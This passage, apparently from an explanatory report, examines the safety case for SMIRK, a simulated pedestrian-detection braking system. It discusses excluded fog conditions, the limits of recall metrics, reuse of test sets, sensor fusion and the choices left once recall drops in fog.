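SMIRK's safety case contains no evidence about fog or darkness because its operational design domain excludes both, and the data requirements exclude images from outside that domain. Leaving these conditions out is legitimate as long as something keeps the car inside the domain, but nothing in the tested system does that.

An early version of the monitor analyzed the whole camera image and showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog. But it was poor at telling pedestrians from geometric shapes, so Borg and colleagues replaced it with one that analyzes only the inside of the detector's boxes. The new monitor can't warn of fog on an empty road, and if the detector misses someone in fog, the monitor has no box to analyze. Tesla's degradation detection system, the subject of the federal investigation, is meant to detect poor visibility, which SMIRK does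 not do.

The simulator also limits what the evidence can support, even in sunny weather. Apart from moving clouds, little varies between scenes unless the team scripts it. All pedestrians have the same radar signature. The verification set has over 200,000 images of pedestrians, but they show only three different human figures, so the sample size for a claim about people in general is three. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out how the argument would carry over to a real car, and they warn against ever installing SMIRK in one.

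### Can accuracy figures establish safety?

Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, argue that the usual metrics can hardly support a safety argument, because no detector will find everyone and averages count distant pedestrians as much as near ones. They would require the detector to find every object that matters for safety, or at least to signal low confidence when it might be wrong, and they want metrics that penalise repeated misses. Even then, they say, in many cases nobody can calculate what score makes a detector safe.

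Borg and colleagues reply that their evidence goes beyond the model and that they have shown enough by following AMLAS. They are right that the evidence goes beyond the model, since their targets depend on distance and on repeated misses, and the simulated drives test whether the car brakes. But they don't answer the objection about thresholds, because they took the 93 percent threshold from an illustrative example.

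SMIRK's results also support Willers and colleagues' expectation that averages make a detector look worse than it is. The 97.9 percent average did so because it included a child too far away to matter much. The average within 50 metres made the detector look better than it is by masking its worse results for the construction worker. A safety case can still use recall, but it has to state recall for each group of people at the distances where a miss is dangerous, and explain why that level is enough.

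More recent work focuses on the safety argument that uses these numbers. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) lists fourteen concerns so that developers can state which one a safeguard addresses and to what extent. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) builds on Assurance 2.0, a method in which developers record "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. For SMIRK, a reviewer could record the worker's 9 percent miss rate as a defeater of the claim that the system misses at most 7 percent of nearby pedestrians.

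Feifel's dissertation, defended in December 2025, proposes a method for building a safety argument for camera-based pedestrian detection. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still see gaps between the assurance of autonomous AI and that of conventional safety-critical systems.

Developers have also used AMLAS outside driving. Paterson and colleagues mention aerospace and healthcare, and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists, alongside SMIRK, a satellite system for detecting wildfires. The satellite system's developer first applied the method to a simulated mission, so that example too began without evidence from real operation.

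### After recall falls

Suppose a company builds a real version of SMIRK, tests it in fog, and finds that recall within 50 metres drops from 98 to 85 percent. The company can respond in several ways, and each needs its own evidence.

The quickest option is to narrow the operational design domain. The company could exclude fog, but the car would then have to recognise fog in time, so the company would need to test a fog detector as carefully as the pedestrian detector. It could also lower the car's maximum speed in fog. If recall in fog is acceptable only up to 25 metres, the braking formula from the previous section gives a maximum of about 52 km/h, assuming a delay of half a second and firm braking. The company cannot exclude people in the same way, because no operational design domain can keep construction workers off the road.

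If the monitor rejects construction workers because they are unfamiliar, adding them to SMIRK's training data would probably fix the weakness itself. But once the developers have used verification results to choose new training data, they need fresh verification data to test the retrained system, and SMIRK's team had already used all eight pedestrian figures.

Willers and colleagues warn that repeated use of one test set leads developers to overestimate performance. Suppose the standard error of measured recall is one point and the developers test 20 equally good versions. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will score, on average, almost two points above its true recall.

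The new data also have to contain the condition that caused the problem. When Gauerhof and colleagues compared a public driving dataset with their own requirements, they found no one running and no fog, although their domain included fog. Most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. The dataset did include snow, but only on the ground. In those images, small unobstructed pedestrians had a lower log-average miss rate (39 percent) than in the dataset as a whole (47 percent). A developer who looked only at the snow label would have concluded that snow was no problem, without having tested the detector in falling snow.

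Adding a sensor raises recall only if the car can act on either sensor alone. SMIRK brakes only when its radar and camera both detect the pedestrian. If each sensor found 98 percent of pedestrians and their misses were independent, SMIRK would miss about 4 percent, compared with 2 percent for a single sensor. Requiring both protects against ghost braking but can only lower recall. Letting the car brake when either sensor detects a pedestrian would raise recall but also let through the false alarms of both, so the company would have to redo its argument about ghost braking.

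A monitor can help if its warning triggers a safer response than ignoring the detector. SMIRK's monitor cancels the braking and leaves the driver to deal with the object, which is appropriate when the object is a pyramid but not when it is a construction worker. In fog, a visibility monitor that slowed the car or alerted the driver would be more useful. The safety case would then have to cover that monitor's own misses and false warnings.

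If none of this reduces the risk enough, the company shouldn't deploy the system in fog. Gauerhof and colleagues were in this position with their experimental detector, which had a log-average miss rate of 29 percent for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels. They also had no data to test several of their requirements.

The decision is harder for driver assistance than for a driverless car. If a driverless car misses 15 percent of nearby pedestrians in fog, nobody is there to take over. A braking assistant supports a driver who would otherwise have no assistant, so a system that finds 85 percent could still prevent some crashes. The company would have to weigh the crashes prevented against those caused by ghost braking, and against the chance that drivers who trust the system pay less attention in fog.
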